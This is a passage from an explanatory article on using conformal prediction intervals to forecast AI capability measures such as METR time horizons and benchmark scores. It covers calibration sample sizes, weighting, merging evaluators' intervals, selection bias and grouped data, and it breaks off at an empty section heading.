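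The guarantee fails if the forecaster uses the calibration errors to choose the rule. Angelopoulos and colleagues ask in an exercise why coverage is no longer guaranteed when someone picks whichever of two ready-made rules has the smaller squared error on the calibration set. Part of that rule's advantage may be luck, which won't carry over to the next case.

The damage can be large when there are few cases. Suppose a forecaster has nine calibration cases and $J$ equally good rules, whose errors are independent of one another, and keeps the rule with the narrowest 90% interval. The actual coverage is then

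$$\prod_{i=1}^{J} \frac{9i}{9i+1} ,$$

which is 90% for one rule, 85% for two and 73% for ten. Real forecasting rules share much of their error, so the loss would usually be smaller. But someone who adjusts the weights until the past errors look acceptable is doing the same thing, perhaps without keeping count of the attempts.

### How many past cases it takes

The procedure needs a $k$-th smallest error to exist, so $k$ can't exceed $m$. This requires $(m+1)(1-\alpha) \le m$, which rearranges to

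$$m \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1 .$$

A 90% interval therefore needs at least 9 calibration cases, a 95% interval 19 and a 99% interval 99. With fewer, the only interval that carries the guarantee is infinitely wide. The 19 invented errors give these intervals round the forecast of 32 hours:

| Nominal coverage | Fewest cases needed | Error used, in doublings | Interval, in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10th smallest, 0.5 | 23 to 45 |
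| 80% | 4 | 16th smallest, 0.9 | 17 to 60 |
| 90% | 9 | 18th smallest, 1.2 | 14 to 74 |
| 95% | 19 | 19th smallest, 1.5 | 11 to 91 |
| 99% | 99 | none | unlimited |

With the minimum number of cases, the width of the 95% interval depends only on the largest error. If the largest of the 19 errors had been 3 doublings instead of 1.5, the 95% interval would have run from 4 to 256 hours, while the 90% interval would have stayed the same.

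These minimums count calibration cases only. A forecaster who uses half the record for fitting needs 38 past cases for a 95% interval. A yearly survey would take nine years to collect enough outcomes for a 90% interval, even with no fitting. Thirty past forecasts are too few for a finite 99% interval unless the forecaster assumes something about the shape of the errors.

### The full-sample version

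The errors used to set the interval's width should come from cases held back from fitting. Errors on the cases used to fit the rule are too small, because the fitting procedure has already adjusted the rule to them. Suppose the rule forecasts the next value as the average of ten independent past values with variance $\sigma^2$. The errors on the ten past values have variance $0.9\sigma^2$, because each value has pulled the average towards itself, while the error on the next value has variance $1.1\sigma^2$. The gap grows as the rule gets more adjustable, and Lei and colleagues warn that intervals built from the errors of the same fit can fall far short of their nominal coverage.

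Full conformal prediction solves this by putting the new case into the fit as well. Its outcome is unknown, so the forecaster tries out many candidate values. For each candidate $y$, the forecaster adds it to the $n$ past cases as if it had happened, refits all the statistical models and weights, and computes all $n+1$ errors. The candidate's score is the share of errors at least as large as its own:

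$$\pi(y) = \frac{1 + \#\{\, i \le n : R_{y,i} \ge R_{y,n+1} \,\}}{n+1} .$$

The interval consists of every candidate $y$ with $\pi(y) > \alpha$. When $y$ equals the actual outcome, the new case has influenced the fit in the same way as every other case, so the rank argument applies again and gives the same bounds, with $n$ in place of $m$.

Paul and Schaffer (2024), in *An Introduction to Conformal Inference for Economists*, build a 50% interval from ten observations, using the average as the forecast. A candidate value stays in the interval if its error is no larger than the sixth smallest error among the ten observations. Adding the candidate 92 makes the average 98.11. Its error is 6.11 and the sixth smallest is 5.75, so 92 is out. Adding 93 instead makes the average 98.21. Its error is 5.21 and the sixth smallest is 5.66, so 93 is in. At the upper end, 105 is in and 106 is out, so among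 whole numbers the interval runs from 93 to 105.

The full version uses every case for both fitting and calibration, but it takes far more computation. With 63 statistical models and 1,000 candidate values, a single interval takes 63,000 fits, compared with 63 for the split version. Unlike the split version, it also requires a fitting procedure whose result doesn't depend on the order of the cases.

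Expert forecasts pose a more basic obstacle to the full version, because nobody can refit a person. Each expert would have to say what they would have predicted had they already known that the next horizon was 40 hours, then do the same for 41 hours, and so on. Any average that includes human judgement therefore needs the split version.

### Choosing the weights

Qu and colleagues' method works with any weights. They examine five approaches in detail:

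- **Equal weights** give each of $M$ forecasters $1/M$.
- **Regression weights**, which Granger and Ramanathan proposed in 1984, are the weights that would have made the squared errors on past data as small as possible. They can be negative and needn't add up to 1.
- **Information-criterion weights** depend on a score that combines each statistical model's fit with a penalty for its number of parameters. A model with score $IC_m$ gets a weight proportional to $\exp(-IC_m/2)$.
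- **Mallows weights** also minimise past squared errors, but with a penalty of $2\hat\sigma^2$ for each parameter, averaged over the models by weight. Here $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated variance of the errors. The penalty makes up for the fact that models with more parameters fit past data better than they predict new data.
- **Jackknife weights** deal with the same problem by leaving out one case at a time, refitting the models on the others and predicting the missing case. The weights minimise the squared errors of those predictions.

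Information-criterion weights often give nearly all the weight to one model. Suppose two statistical models have the same number of parameters and are fitted to the same 100 cases. Under the Akaike criterion, the most common one, their scores differ by 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their error variances. If one model's error variance is 10% lower, the difference is about 10.5, and that model gets about 194 times the weight of the other.

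Economists have long observed that equal weights often beat all of these, because estimating weights introduces error. Suppose two forecasters are unbiased and their errors are independent, with variances of 1 and 1.5. Equal weights give the average an error variance of $(1 + 1.5)/4 = 0.625$. The best possible weights, 0.6 and 0.4, give 0.6, so even knowing these weights exactly would lower the variance by only 4%.

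In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the best weights. Missing the best weight by $\delta$ adds $2.5\delta^2$ to the variance. If the errors are normally distributed and the forecaster picks the weights, adding up to 1, that did best on $n$ past cases, the average value of $\delta^2$ is $0.24/(n-2)$. Estimated weights therefore need more than 26 past cases to beat equal weights on average. This threshold applies when only one weight is unknown, whereas an average of 20 forecasters has 19 unknown weights.

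Equal weights do badly when some forecasters are much worse than others. If two forecasters have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 9, the error variance of the combined forecast is 2.5 with equal weights and 0.9 with the best weights, a difference large enough to justify estimating the weights.

The choice between equal and fitted weights does not affect the coverage guarantee, so it should depend on expected accuracy and on how many cases the forecaster can spare for fitting. For AI forecasts, both usually favour equal weights.

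### What 90% means with only one calibration set

The guarantee is marginal, which means it averages over possible calibration sets as well as over the next case. If many forecasters each had their own 19 past cases and one new case, about 90% of them would get an interval that contains the target. But each forecaster has only one calibration set, and if the errors in it happen to be small, the interval will be too narrow every time that forecaster uses it.

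Angelopoulos and colleagues work out how much this matters when the cases are independent and the errors have a continuous distribution. Each error can be replaced by the probability that a new error would be smaller. These probabilities behave like random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the interval's actual coverage is the $k$-th smallest of them. This coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $m+1-k$. For 19 cases and a 90% interval, the distribution is Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 0.9.

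The probability of poor coverage follows directly. Actual coverage is below 80% only if at least 18 of the 19 random numbers are below 0.8, which has probability

$$19 \times 0.8^{18} \times 0.2 + 0.8^{19} \approx 0.083 .$$

So about one forecaster in twelve would have an interval labelled 90% that misses more than a fifth of the time. The middle 90% of forecasters would have actual coverage between about 77% and 98%. With 99 calibration cases, the chance of coverage falling below 80% drops to about 0.3%.

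A forecaster who wants more protection against a lucky calibration set can use a larger error, such as the largest of the 19. In the invented example, the interval would then be 11 to 91 hours instead of 14 to 74. Actual coverage would fall below 90% only if all 19 random numbers were below 0.9, which has probability $0.9^{19}$, or 13.5%. Using the largest error from 22 cases would lower that probability to just below 10%.

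These calculations require independent cases, not just exchangeable ones. If past errors share a common influence, collecting more of them may not bring the calibration errors closer to their long-run pattern. Most AI forecasters probably have fewer than 19 independent cases, so the spread from 77% to 98% is a best case.

### Tests on simulations, houses and shares

Qu and colleagues tested both the split and full-sample versions of the method on simulated data and two real datasets. They used equal, regression, Mallows and jackknife weights, and two kinds of information-criterion weights.

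One simulation used exchangeable data. Each of its 500 repetitions generated 150 observations from an equation with infinitely many terms and averaged 16 statistical models with between 2 and 17 coefficients, so every model was wrong. The coverage of the 90% intervals was close to or above 90% for every kind of weight. The theorem already guarantees this. With 75 calibration cases, $k$ is 69 and coverage is 69/76, or 90.8%. Theory doesn't determine the width of the intervals, so the result about width is more informative. Split intervals were only slightly longer than full-sample ones, even though their models were fitted to half as much data.

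Another simulation imitated the prediction of share returns from predictors that change slowly. Coverage was again close to the target, but regression weights gave noticeably wider intervals and somewhat lower coverage, which Qu and colleagues could not yet explain. This was a mild test of dependence over time, because the predictors accounted for only a fifth of the variance in returns and the rest was new noise in each period.

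The housing data contain 414 sales in and around Taipei between June 2012 and May 2013. Qu and colleagues had six facts about each sale, including the property's age and its distance from the nearest metro station. They fitted a statistical model to each of the 63 possible combinations of these facts. They predicted each price from the other 413 sales. Coverage was within about one percentage point of the nominal level for every kind of weight.

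Equal weights did worst here, with a typical error of 9.28 in the dataset's price units, against 8.93 or 8.94 for the other weights. Their full-sample 90% intervals were also about 9% longer. Most of the six facts help to predict the price, and equal weighting gives a model that uses one of them as much weight as the model that uses all six. Averaging hardly helped even with good weights, since the largest model alone had a typical error of 8.94.

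The data on the equity premium (the return on shares minus the return on short-term government debt) are closer to a forecaster's real situation, because the months come in a fixed order and the exact guarantee doesn't apply. Qu and colleagues averaged the forecasts of 20 statistical models, each with one predictor. They forecast each of 100 consecutive months from the 212 months before it. The 90% intervals round the averaged forecasts contained the outcome in 90 or 91 of those months, whichever weights were used.

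Here equal weights were the most accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.0016, against 0.0019 or 0.0020 for estimated weights. But a simple random-walk benchmark also scored 0.0016, so the 20 predictors added no visible accuracy. The 90% intervals had the right coverage, but they were about 15 percentage points wide for a single month's return, which would have made them of little use to an investor.

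A hundred forecasts are also a small sample. If the true coverage were 85%, there would still be 90 or more hits about one time in ten. The agreement between the different weights adds little evidence, because they were all tested on the same 100 months.

None of these targets has a trend. The houses all sold within one year, the equity premium is a monthly return rather than a price level, and the simulated series fluctuate around a fixed mean. The experiments show that the method works with wrong models and many kinds of weights, but they don't test it on a quantity like the time horizon, which has grown many times over within a few years.

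### Use in AI forecasting

There appears to be no published conformal interval round a forecast of future AI capability. The closest uses are in evaluating existing AI systems. *SCALES* (2026) predicts evaluation results and puts 90% conformal intervals round the predictions. In a test, the intervals grew wider as the share of an input's yes-or-no features that was randomly changed rose from 20% to 40% to 60%, as they should when inputs look less like the training data. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) puts split conformal intervals round the marks that AI judges give to answers involving images, and calibrates each type of task separately. Researchers in both settings can collect as many calibration cases as they're willing to pay for, whereas a forecaster of next year's AI systems has to wait for such cases.

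Published ranges for AI capability come from other methods. In a January note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Like METR's other intervals, it comes from resampling rather than from forecast errors. It still spans 3.5 doublings, compared with 3 for the invented 95% interval above, so real forecast errors could be larger than the invented ones.

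Other researchers derive their ranges from a statistical model. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) constructs prediction intervals for unmeasured benchmark scores, for example from the results of smaller AI systems in the same family. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives Bayesian intervals for the date when the time horizon will reach 125 years. The 95% interval runs from June 2031 to October 2033 with a linear trajectory, and from July 2028 to March 2032 with a quadratic one. Both trajectories fit the existing data equally well, and neither interval includes the uncertainty about which is right. A conformal interval would account for errors from choosing the wrong trajectory only if they had already appeared in past forecasts, and nobody has a record of forecasts that far ahead.

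For shorter forecasts, some of the data needed for calibration already exists. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicts benchmark scores in two steps, from an AI system's release date to its Elo rating (a score based on head-to-head comparisons) and from that rating to the benchmark score. The paper backtests this method by making forecasts from older data and comparing them with later results. The errors from that test could serve as calibration errors, but the paper also uses the backtest to justify its choice of method, which came second among those tested. Reusing the same errors to set the interval's width would repeat the mistake of choosing a rule by its calibration errors. An interval with a coverage guarantee would need results that played no part in that choice.

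## Merging the intervals of separate evaluators

A conformal interval around an average forecast requires every forecaster's past predictions of the same outcomes, which are sometimes unavailable. Three AI companies might each forecast the next score on a public benchmark but refuse to share their past predictions. Or three research groups might have forecast different AI systems, so their average has no track record. Each company or group can still publish an interval calibrated on its own record, but a reader then has to merge the intervals without seeing the data behind them.

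*Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024) studies how to merge $K$ intervals for the same target, assuming only that each misses it with probability at most $\alpha$. The intervals can depend on one another in any way, which suits AI forecasts because one unexpectedly good system can surprise every forecaster at once.

### Majority vote

The majority-vote rule keeps every value that lies in more than half of the intervals. Suppose five forecasters give these 90% intervals for the next time horizon, in hours (the numbers are invented): 8 to 30, 10 to 40, 14 to 60, 20 to 90 and 25 to 120. The rule keeps 50 hours, which lies in three of the five intervals, and drops 70 hours, which lies in only two. The merged interval runs from 14 to 60 hours.

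The guarantee comes from Markov's inequality: if a quantity is never negative and has average $a$, the probability that it reaches $t$ is at most $a/t$. (If it reached $t$ more often, those occasions alone would push the average above $a$.) Let $N$ be the number of intervals that miss. Its average is at most $K\alpha$, even if the misses are dependent, because averages always add up. The merged set misses only when at least half of the intervals miss, so

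$$P(\text{the merged set misses}) = P\left(N \ge \tfrac{K}{2}\right) \le \frac{K\alpha}{K/2} = 2\alpha .$$

When $K$ is odd, the merged set can miss the true value only if at least $(K+1)/2$ of the intervals miss it, which lowers the bound on the merged set's miss rate to $2\alpha K/(K+1)$. For 90% intervals, the bound is 15% with three forecasters and 16.7% with five.

The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose three intervals never miss alone or all together, but each of the three pairs misses together 5% of the time. Each interval then misses 10% of the time, and the majority misses 15% of the time. This pattern is contrived, and other patterns give better coverage. Five identical 90% intervals would give merged coverage of 90%, and five that miss independently would give more than 99%. AI forecasters who share data and assumptions probably produce intervals closer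 to the identical case.

Gasparin and Ramdas found in experiments that merged sets contained the target more often than guaranteed. They simulated small datasets and built 20 intervals from each at 95% nominal coverage. The majority-vote set contained the target 97% of the time, against a guaranteed minimum of 90%. They also predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings with four methods, and merging the methods' 95% intervals gave 95.1% coverage.

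In the Parkinson's test, the four methods' intervals had average widths of 13.3, 32.5, 40.1 and 40.2 points, and the merged intervals averaged 29.5. Majority vote never gives a set wider than the widest interval, but here its sets were on average more than twice as wide as the best method's intervals, because three poor methods could outvote a good one. The reader can give better forecasters more weight, and the $2\alpha$ guarantee still holds if the reader fixes the weights before seeing the intervals.

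Majority vote also limits the damage from a bad evaluator. If one of five intervals always misses, the merged set misses only when at least two of the other four do. If those four each have 95% coverage, Markov's inequality bounds the probability of a miss at $4 \times 0.05 / 2$, or 10%.

### Intersection, union and the number of past cases

The intersection keeps only the values that lie in every interval, so it misses the true value whenever any interval does. Each of the $K$ intervals misses with probability at most $\alpha$, so the intersection has coverage of at least $1 - K\alpha$, which is only 50% for five 90% intervals. The union keeps every value that lies in at least one interval, so its coverage is at least $1-\alpha$.

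*Conformalized Super Learner* (2026) points out that one overly narrow interval can ruin the coverage of an intersection, and one very wide interval can make a union uninformative.

To guarantee 90% coverage by majority vote for any number of evaluators, each evaluator has to supply a 95% interval, which takes at least 19 calibration cases. For five evaluators, the sharper bound for odd numbers reduces this slightly:

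| Rule for five intervals | Merged interval in the example, in hours | Guaranteed coverage from 90% intervals | Level each needs for a merged 90% | Fewest calibration cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 25 to 30 | 50% | 98% | 49 |
| Majority vote | 14 to 60 | 83% | 94% | 16 |
| Union | 8 to 120 | 90% | 90% | 9 |

The evaluators don't all have to use the same coverage level. *Aggregating Conformal Prediction Sets via α-Allocation* (2025) divides the permitted error unequally among the intervals before intersecting them. But an evaluator with a short record can't use a very small share of the error, since a 99% interval requires at least 99 past cases.

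Averaging the forecasts first requires only nine cases for a 90% interval, provided that all the forecasters predicted the same nine. Averaging first is usually the better choice when this shared record exists. Qu and colleagues' method keeps the full 90% guarantee, whereas separate intervals contain no information about how much the forecasters' errors cancel out.

### Median endpoints work, mean endpoints may not

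A majority-vote set can have a gap. If three intervals run from 2 to 10, 2 to 4 and 8 to 10, the values that lie in at least two of them are 2 to 4 and 8 to 10. A reader who wants a single interval can take the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends, which here gives 2 to 10.

The median interval has the same $1 - 2\alpha$ guarantee. If the target is below the median lower end, at least half of the intervals start above it, and if it's above the median upper end, at least half end below it. At least half of the intervals therefore miss whenever the median interval does, so Markov's inequality applies as before. The median interval always contains the whole majority-vote set, and in the five-forecaster example the two are identical.

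Economists use the same idea for confidence intervals. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) repeats an analysis over many random splits of the data, reports the median lower and upper endpoints, and lowers the stated confidence from $1-\alpha$ to $1-2\alpha$.

Averaging the endpoints has no such guarantee, though it looks just as reasonable. Suppose eleven forecasters predict a benchmark score. Each time, one of them, chosen at random, is 50 points too high, and the other ten are wrong by exactly 1 point in either direction. Each forecaster is wrong by 1 point in ten cases out of eleven, or 91%, so with a long record each one's 90% interval extends 1 point either side of the forecast. The average of the eleven forecasts is between 3.6 and 5.5 points too high. The interval between the mean endpoints also extends only 1 point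 either side of that average, so it never contains the target, while the interval between the median endpoints always does.

Averaging the forecasts before calibrating would have worked here, because the past errors of the average would all have been between 3.6 and 5.5 points, and the conformal interval would have been wide enough to allow for them. The mean-endpoint interval fails because it is centred on an uncalibrated average but takes its width from the errors of individual forecasters.

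Real forecasters rarely behave like this, and averaging endpoints can help in practice. Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, reanalysed intervals that people had given in two earlier studies. Averaging the intervals, taking medians and applying several other simple rules all reduced the usual overconfidence. *Combining Interval Forecasts* compares such rules in simulations and on professionals' forecasts, and finds that which rules perform better depends on how overconfident the forecasters are and how much their forecasts depend on one another. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) describes forecasts for the United States that were combined by taking means or medians of the individual forecasters' quantiles, which generally gave 95% intervals of middling width. These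 results support averaging endpoints as a rule of thumb, but they don't establish what coverage to expect when forecasting AI capability.

### Merging intervals from repeated splits

A single forecaster can also get several intervals, because each random split of the past cases into fitting and calibration sets gives a different one. Merging the intervals from many splits makes the final interval depend less on any one split.

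Lei and colleagues considered intersecting $N$ such intervals, each built at miscoverage level $\alpha/N$ to preserve the guarantee. They proved that under fairly general conditions the intersection gets wider as $N$ grows, and they recommended a single split. Solari and Djordjilović (2021), in *Multi Split Conformal Prediction*, used voting instead and tested it on crime rates in American communities, with 51 random splits of 200 cases. The voting rules that needed no extra assumptions did worse than a single split because they were too conservative. A version that assumes a particular shape for the distribution of the number of misses gave about the same coverage and width as a single split, and its results varied much less.

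This is of limited use for AI forecasts, because cases that come in a fixed order allow few sensible splits to merge.

### Choosing the narrowest interval

The narrowest of five valid 90% intervals may be narrow partly because its calibration cases happened to be easy, as can happen with any rule chosen by its calibration errors. Yang and Kuchibhotla (2021), in *Selection and Aggregation of Conformal Prediction Sets*, call reporting the narrowest interval a form of cherry-picking.

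*Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of how selecting the smallest set can destroy coverage. For each prediction, one of $K$ methods, chosen at random, returns an empty set, and the others return every possible value. With ten methods, each has 90% coverage, but the smallest set never contains the true value because it is always empty.

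For conformal intervals calibrated on the same cases, the loss is limited. Yang and Kuchibhotla prove that with $m$ independent calibration cases, the narrowest of $K$ intervals has coverage of at least

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{m}\right)(1-\alpha) - \frac{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2K)} + \tfrac{1}{3}}{\sqrt{m}} .$$

The guarantee depends heavily on the number of cases and only slightly on the number of intervals, which enters through a logarithm. With five 90% intervals, guaranteed coverage is about 62% for 19 cases, and raising it to 85% takes about 750 cases. Actual coverage may be much higher than this lower bound, but a forecaster with 19 cases cannot check whether it is.

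Yang and Kuchibhotla's other method restores the full guarantee by choosing the forecaster on one set of cases and calibrating that forecaster's interval on a separate set. At 90% coverage, each step needs at least nine cases, so the method needs at least 18 in total.

Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024) avoid the extra split in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*. They explain that coverage fails because the choice depends on the errors in the calibration cases but not on the error in the new case, so the cases are no longer exchangeable after the choice. Their remedy, borrowed from full conformal prediction, is to add the new case to the calibration set with each candidate value of the target and choose again each time.

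Suppose the rules are scored by absolute error, and the winning rule is the one from the earlier invented example, which has 19 calibration cases. It forecasts 32 hours, with an interval of 1.2 doublings either side (14 to 74 hours). The losing rule, calibrated on the same cases, forecasts 42 hours. If its 17th smallest error is no more than 1.2 doublings, the losing rule could have won had the new case been included, so the method adds a band of 1.2 doublings either side of 42 hours. The combined interval then runs from 14 to about 97 hours.

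Liang and colleagues compared the methods on data about protein structure, with 400 candidate statistical models and 500 calibration cases:

| Method | Coverage (target 90%) | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowest interval, no correction | 88.1% | 13.56 |
| Separate cases for choosing and calibrating | 90.2% | 14.44 |
| Choosing again with the new case included | 89.9% | 14.18 |
| Narrowest interval, run at a stricter level to offset Yang and Kuchibhotla's bound | 99.2% | 19.76 |

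The uncorrected method lost only about 2 points here, but in simulations with 100 cases it lost much more as the number of models grew. The stricter level was useless in those simulations because it made the intervals infinite even with two models.

All of these corrections require the calibration errors, which a reader who has only the published intervals doesn't have. Hegazy and colleagues' method needs only the intervals. It picks one at random, favouring narrow ones but capping the probability of picking any particular one. If the cap is $c/K$, the chosen interval misses with probability at most

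$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{c}{K}\,\alpha = c\,\alpha .$$

With five intervals and $c = 2$, the method picks each of the two narrowest with probability 40% and the third with probability 20%, and never picks the two widest. The guaranteed coverage is $1 - 2\alpha$, the same as for majority vote, so a merged 90% interval again requires individual 95% intervals. But someone who dislikes the result can draw again. Gasparin and Ramdas also offer randomised versions of their vote, but recommend the non-random one when people are involved in the analysis.

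A forecaster who compares methods year after year faces the same problem. *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026) compares interval widths only among methods that meet a coverage requirement, but being on the resulting shortlist doesn't guarantee a method's future coverage.

### When the intervals don't overlap

If two intervals for the same target don't overlap, at least one of them misses it. Two valid 95% intervals should therefore fail to overlap at most 10% of the time. Likewise, a majority-vote set made from valid $1-\alpha$ intervals is empty with probability at most $2\alpha$, since an empty set always misses. If evaluators' intervals repeatedly fail to overlap, either some of them have lower coverage than stated or they concern different targets.

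Evaluators of AI capability may be forecasting different quantities, and time horizons on benchmark tasks and on companies' own work can differ several-fold. Suppose two evaluators forecast a workplace horizon of 4 to 10 hours and 5 to 12 hours, and a third forecasts that METR's next published figure will be 20 to 60 hours. All three forecasts can be correct. Majority vote gives 5 to 10 hours and the median endpoints give 5 to 12, so both methods exclude the only forecast relevant to a reader who wants METR's figure. The union includes that forecast, but it also includes the 4 to 12 hours covered by the workplace forecasts.

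Taking the median of the endpoints can hide the fact that evaluators' intervals have different targets, because it always produces an interval, even when no two of the original intervals overlap. Wide intervals can also overlap when their targets differ. Before merging the intervals, a reader should therefore look at them separately and ask each evaluator exactly which number the interval is meant to contain.

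## Which past cases can stand in for the next one

Once a forecaster has chosen a target, the past errors must be exchangeable with the next one, and exchangeability is defined only for a specified unit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine developers have each released two AI systems in each of three generations, and that a forecaster predicted all 54 systems' scores on ten benchmarks of 100 tasks each. That gives 540 forecast errors, but the number of cases they represent depends on the question.

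With $m$ exchangeable cases, the highest coverage that a finite interval can guarantee is $m/(m+1)$, which comes from using the largest past error.

| Prediction | Unit | Units in the example | Highest guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new task from one of the benchmarks | Task | 100 | 99.0% |
| A known system's score on a new benchmark | Benchmark | 10 | 90.9% |
| A new system of the latest generation | System | 18 | 94.7% |
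| A system from a new developer | Developer | 9 | 90.0% |
| A system of the next generation | Generation | 3 | 75.0% |

Each figure assumes that the units in its row are exchangeable, and evidence for one row doesn't carry over to another. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) similarly argues that, for benchmarks in general, moving to more tasks made by the same rule, to a new kind of task, and to a new version of an AI system are separate steps that each need their own evidence.

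### Five predictions, from a new task to a new generation

The evaluator can make the exchangeability assumption true only for a new task. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that values drawn at random without replacement from a finite set are exchangeable, whatever the set contains. An evaluator who shuffles a benchmark's tasks and holds some back therefore makes those tasks exchangeable with the rest, even if a few are extremely hard. Held-out tasks can behave much like public ones in practice. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), scores on the two sets differed by 2.7 points on average, and about 93% of pairs of entries ranked in the same order on both. But random selection no longer ensures exchangeability once a developer trains on the public tasks, and it covers only tasks that were in the pool. METR's tasks come in families, so the calibration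 set usually includes others from the same family as a randomly drawn task. It includes none from a new family, and METR has good reason to make new families harder.

Past cases are a weaker stand-in when predicting a known system's score on a new benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predict missing scores from a table of systems and benchmarks, and set the interval for one benchmark from the errors on the others. In a test on 23 benchmarks with at least 30 scores each, the intervals narrowed as they revealed more of the target benchmark's scores, from five up to twenty. A newly published benchmark doesn't have twenty scores yet, and people don't choose new benchmarks at random. They often build them because AI systems have mastered the old ones. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which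 few systems have yet done well. If so, their predictions for stronger systems on those benchmarks would be too low, and errors on older benchmarks wouldn't show it.

According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), lasting differences between AI systems explain less of the variation in agents' results than the combined effects of the scaffold (the software that lets a system use tools), how well a system suits a particular benchmark, and how well it suits a particular task.

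Past systems are reasonable stand-ins for a new system of the same generation if they came out within a few months of it and their developers trained them in similar ways. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) treats each AI system as one case and uses AI judges' verdicts to put an interval around its win rate on Arena, a site where people compare two systems' answers. In a test that left out one system at a time, every interval contained the system's human win rate, and the median width was 6.7 percentage points. This is a good result for a fixed pool of systems, but it doesn't test forecasting, because the intervals for earlier systems can use data from later ones.

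Systems from one developer may also share their errors, in which case the 18 systems in the example are closer to nine pairs than to 18 independent cases. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* accounts for this by estimating a common ability for each family of systems, but its intervals then depend on the statistical model being right.

Claude systems are unexpectedly strong in coding and Gemini systems with images, which Ho and colleagues call weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. If they're right, one developer's errors resemble each other more than they resemble a competitor's, and the 540 errors aren't exchangeable for predicting a newcomer. The developers themselves might be exchangeable if the newcomer is much like the nine before it, but no random draw ensures that. For example, a newcomer might have trained on an established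 company's outputs, which would tie its errors to that company's without making the two systems behave alike.

Generations of AI systems come in one order, and nothing comparable to random sampling picks the next one. Errors from three generations could support at most a 75% interval, even if the fourth resembled them. The fourth may differ because the growth rate can change. The benchmarks may also work less well. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* points out that a benchmark can reliably rank a varied set of older systems and then fail to separate the current leaders. A forecaster who applies old errors to the next generation is making a judgement about AI progress that the coverage theorem doesn't support.

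### Conformal prediction for grouped data

Statisticians have developed methods for cases where errors come in groups and the next case belongs to a new group. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, considered data such as several measurements on each of several patients. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, named the assumption hierarchical exchangeability. It means that reordering the groups, or the observations within a group, doesn't change the joint distribution.

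Their method, hierarchical conformal prediction, gives every group the same total weight, however many errors it has. Suppose there are $K$ developers in the calibration set and developer $k$ has $N_k$ errors $R_{k,i}$. The half-width of the interval is the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\#\{i : R_{k,i}\le t\}}{N_k}\;\ge\;1-\alpha .$$

Each fraction is the share of one developer's errors that fit inside the band. The division by $K+1$ instead of $K$ leaves room for the new developer, whose errors nobody has seen. Since no share can exceed 1, the left-hand side can't exceed $K/(K+1)$, so the earlier minimum number of calibration cases becomes a minimum number of developers. A 90% interval for an unseen developer needs at least nine exchangeable developers, however many scores each one has. With exactly nine, the band has to be as wide as the largest error that any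 of them produced. With 19, it has to contain 94.7% of a developer's errors on average. (Dunn and colleagues' version needs more than nine groups, because it keeps borderline values that Lee and colleagues' version drops.)

An extreme example shows why extra scores from the same developers don't help. Suppose a forecaster predicts 100 scores from each of five developers and always misses a given developer's scores by the same amount. Someone who treats the 500 errors as exchangeable takes the 451st smallest for a 90% interval, and that error belongs to the developer with the largest error. A sixth developer's error is below it with probability 5/6, so the interval's coverage is 83%. Coverage would still be 83% with 10,000 scores from each developer.

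Lee and colleagues compared their method with three of Dunn and colleagues' on simulated data, with a target of 80% and half of the groups set aside for calibration:

| Method | 20 groups of 2: coverage | Width | 100 groups of 5: coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical conformal prediction | 85.5% | 5.42 | 81.3% | 3.84 |
| Average the groups' error distributions | 76.6% | 4.36 | 79.5% | 3.69 |
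| Draw one error from each group | 81.8% | 4.82 | 80.5% | 3.85 |
| Find a limit within each group, then across groups | 89.4% | 5.75 | 96.3% | 6.34 |

Averaging the error distributions gives the narrowest intervals because it does not allow for the new group. Lee and colleagues prove that its coverage can fall to $K/(K+1)$ times the stated level, where $K$ is the number of groups, so with nine developers a 90% interval has guaranteed coverage of only 81%. Drawing one error from each group makes the drawn errors exchangeable in the ordinary sense, but the interval then depends on which errors are drawn. When Dunn and colleagues repeated the draw 1,000 times on the same 100 groups, the lower end of the 90% interval ranged from −3.6 to −1.7.

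A forecaster predicting the next score from a developer already in the record can use that developer's past errors alone, but needs about nine of them. Other developers' results can improve the forecast at the centre of the interval, but they don't reduce the number of errors needed.

A new developer that has already published a few scores falls between these cases. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) uses about half of those scores to adjust the forecast and the rest for calibration. Because the newcomer has fewer scores than the established developers, the method randomly picks one of them, assigns its number of scores to the newcomer and removes that established developer from the calibration set. This only slightly reduces the number of established developers needed. With eight scores from the newcomer and 20 from each established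 developer, a finite 90% interval requires eight established developers instead of nine. With a ninth score, the newcomer's own forecast errors would be enough for a finite 90% interval.

Unlike Lee and colleagues, Mallick and colleagues also assume that a group's size is unrelated to how its observations behave. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because evaluators have more reason to test strong systems than weak ones.

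### An audit of the public record

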